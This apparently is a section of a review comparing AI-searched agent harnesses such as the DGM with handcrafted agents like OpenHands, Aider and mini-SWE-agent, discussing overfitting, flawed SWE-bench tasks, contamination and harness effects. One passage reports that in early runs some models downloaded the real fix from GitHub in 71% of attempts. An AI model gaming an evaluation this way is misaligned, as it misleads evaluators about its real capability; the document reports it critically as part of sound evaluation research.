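There are good reasons to expect automated search to overfit a benchmark more than human developers do. A search tries more candidates, usually on fewer tasks. If every version of an agent truly solves 40% of tasks, the best score among five versions on 500 tasks will be about 2.5 points too high, compared with about 15 for the best of 80 versions on 60 tasks. A proposer also reads every log and can turn what it finds into code within minutes. Human developers usually have customers, whose complaints lead them to design for more than the benchmark.

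But people also try many versions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research showing that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day. In that research, 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain in score with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled, which looks more like wasted effort than overfitting.

The most direct evidence comes from tasks that the search had not used. On these, the HGM agent performed about as well as SWE-agent, and Xu's best harness about as well as Codex. Even these tests may favour the handcrafted agents. The HGM tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, which is public, so SWE-agent's developers could have tuned their agent on them.

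### The DGM against OpenHands

For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with OpenHands, which on 16 April 2025 was the highest-scoring open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. Both agents ran on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 200 tasks the DGM had used, OpenHands solved 51.0% and the best DGM agent solved 50.0%, a difference of two tasks.

This is a fairer test than most, because the model and the tasks were the same. However, it did not equalise computation per task, and all 200 tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. About three-quarters come from Django, compared with under half in the full benchmark. OpenHands did about as well on all 500 tasks, scoring 53.0%. Running the DGM agent on the remaining 300 would be a good test, since its search never used them.

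Luck probably helped both agents, because each was the best of many. It may have helped the DGM agent more, because the search selected that agent by its score on these same tasks. The result supports Zhang and colleagues' statement that the DGM performs about as well as open-source agents, but not a claim that it beats them. They also say that it performed worse than the best closed-source agents, which skilled teams had spent a long time tuning.

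### The DGM against Aider

The DGM won more clearly on Polyglot, against Aider, a popular open-source programming assistant. Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the main score allows a second attempt after the model sees the errors from the failed tests. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt and never showed the agent the test results, a setup they consider more realistic.

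Aider's own leaderboard lists scores after both the first and second attempts, so a comparison on equal terms is possible. All the agents in the table used o3-mini.

| Agent | Attempts | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| DGM starting agent | 1 | 14.2% |
| Aider, medium reasoning effort | 1 | 19.1% |
| Aider, high reasoning effort | 1 | 21.0% |
| Best DGM agent | 1 | 30.7% |
| Aider, medium reasoning effort | 2, with test errors | 53.8% |
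| Aider, high reasoning effort | 2, with test errors | 60.4% |

With one attempt each, the DGM agent leads Aider by 10 to 12 points, or between two and three standard errors. One lucky search is unlikely to have produced this lead, because Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and the scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the search itself.

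However, in its one attempt the DGM agent can run commands and test its own code before submitting, whereas Aider's first attempt is normally a single reply from the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate a cost of $5 for 60 exercises, or about 8 cents each, while Aider's run at medium effort cost about 4 cents per exercise, including second attempts. Aider's makers describe it as a pair programmer, so a test that never returns error messages leaves out much of what it does. A fairer comparison would give both agents a second attempt with the test errors.

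The DGM paper adds that people had developed and tested Aider against Polyglot for over a year. This can't be right, because the Aider (2024) post introduced Polyglot as a new benchmark on 21 December 2024, less than four months before the comparison. Aider is older than Polyglot, but its developers had much less time to tune it to these exercises than the paper suggests. The DGM beat a good general-purpose assistant with a design found by searching specifically for this benchmark and model.

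### Flaws in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has become a poor measure of both kinds of agent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). For example, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

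OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning a model saw the tasks or their solutions in training. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI's three published examples are all among the 200 tasks in the DGM comparison. These results do not show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had memorized them.

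If Claude had memorized some fixes, both the DGM agent and OpenHands could have benefited, because they used the same model. Contamination therefore distorts comparisons between different models more than it distorts this one. Both agents were also scored on the same faulty tests, but a search may produce agents fitted to those tests. The DGM gave its diagnosing model the hidden tests for failed tasks, but these tests are public, so human developers can read them too.

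These faults matter more now that scores are so high. Vals AI's since-archived *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026. If the model attempted all 500 tasks, it failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. A strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, but another likely explanation is that it remembered the original fix.

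OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed many of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. CHASE and TransHarness both used this benchmark, so the small differences they report are harder to interpret.

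An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access. Scores from runs without such a block are weak evidence of any harness's quality.

### What a very small agent can do

Mini-SWE-agent, a harness with a single shell tool and no way to shorten a long conversation, also raises doubts about the value of handcrafted agents' complexity. SWE-bench's makers announced in July 2025 that it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with 100 lines of Python. The 100 lines seem to cover only the agent's core, since Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the program at about 9,000 lines. In April 2025, the much more elaborate OpenHands had led the checked open-source agents with 53.0%. Mini-SWE-agent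 probably scored higher mostly because it used a better model.

Claude Opus 5 scored its 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, and the next two models on the Vals AI list, at 96.4% and 96.2%, also used it. These scores don't show that mini-SWE-agent beats other harnesses, but a more elaborate harness could raise them by at most three or four points.

Liu and Han tested this directly by running seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two much larger products, Claude Code and OpenCode. They also repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks each solved, with commas separating repeat runs.

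| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No harness was best for every model. In the median comparison, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

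The exceptions involved particular pairs of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. In 34 attempts, the model's reply hit a length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. Of those attempts, 33 failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The choice of harness still matters. The handcrafted agents that Lee and colleagues compared on TerminalBench-2 scored very differently with the same model. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade of the harness, test environments and token limits, but all three changed at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the harness alone.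 A bad harness can evidently lower a good model's score a lot, but once the basic tools work, further engineering seems to add much less, at least in repairing code.

Consistent with this, the DGM and Xu's search both got much of their gain from fixing basic weaknesses in the starting agent. A search that starts with a sound harness has less to fix, and its gains are harder to measure. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 445 tasks will detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time, while a test on 45 tasks will detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Human teams have the same problem. One vendor advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code, which a single run on a few hundred tasks could not establish.

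Any new agent design, whether by a person or an AI system, should therefore at least beat a small working agent. The small agent may also be cheaper to run, but not always. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about twice as much per task as mini-SWE-agent, and OpenCode cost less than either. Tools found by automated search have still improved on vendor-built harnesses in games, where a shell and a short prompt leave more room for improvement.

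### AI-designed methods against the human best

AI systems also compete with human designers outside agent design. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents develop machine-learning methods for six tasks, including identifying bird species, classifying emotions in text and forecasting the weather. Each agent attempted each task twice, once with a prepared collection of human papers and code and once without, for a total of 72 configurations. In each configuration, the agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions for scoring.

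The agents matched or beat the best published human result in 10 of the 72 configurations, across three of the six tasks. Eight of the ten were in emotion classification, where the best agent scored 0.564 and the best human method 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 narrowly beat the human result on birds, and Claude Code with GLM 5.2 beat it on weather. No agent reached the human result on the other three tasks. On one of them, the forecasting task ETTh1, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human method's.

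Here too, both the agent and human figures are the best of many attempts. Each agent figure is the highest of up to ten scores, and each human figure is the best of 24 to 81 entries collected for that task. The human researchers had years and the agents had a day, so the agents' ten successes are impressive. But winning on one task did not make an agent likely to win on another, which counts against the word "reliably". Newer models may well do better.

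Yang and colleagues also broke each method into modules and compared the design choices in each. Nearly half of the AI-designed methods matched a human method in every module, and 96.8% fell within the range of designs that people had already explored. This resembles how ADAS and Meta-Harness built on handmade agents. The approach is productive, but it means that the human designs a searched design is compared against also contributed to its success.

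### Fitting one domain on purpose

Defenders of search can reply that a close fit to one kind of task may be what the user wants. A law firm doesn't need its contract-reading agent to repair software, and the firm can run another search when it has a different job. Kapoor and colleagues support part of this argument. They say that an agent's purpose determines whether a narrow fit is a fault, and that the more general an agent should be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from those used to develop it. An agent for one firm's contracts would need a test on new contracts, while an agent for all office work would need a test on new kinds of work.

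Liu and Han found that the best harness changed with the model, which is another reason to rerun a search. A proposer reading OpenCode's logs from runs with Qwen3.8-27B could plausibly have detected the unfinished replies. Doing this for every new model would be tedious for people, but a program could do it fairly easily.

Some shortcuts are unjustified even in a specialised agent. For example, STeP's rule for finding profiles would break on the site it was written for if that site's addresses changed. Searching for agent designs requires a reliable way to score the agents' work, which many businesses lack for their own tasks.

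ADAS ran a separate search in each field, but the seven handcrafted agents it outperformed were general-purpose designs. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a ready-made agent and a search costing a few hundred dollars. To show that the search produces better agents than an engineer does, researchers would have to give the engineer the same practice questions and budget in each field.

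Current AI systems cannot yet reliably build an agent to meet a stated need. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 25 tasks, each of which was to create, edit or optimise an agent for such a need. The coding agents could practise on a few example cases, and the final test used held-out cases chosen to cover the whole requirement. None of the coding agents came close to meeting the requirements, and the agents they built that worked on the examples regularly failed on the held-out cases. A harness search usually has dozens or hundreds of scored tasks to learn from, so it may do better for a company that can supply that many.
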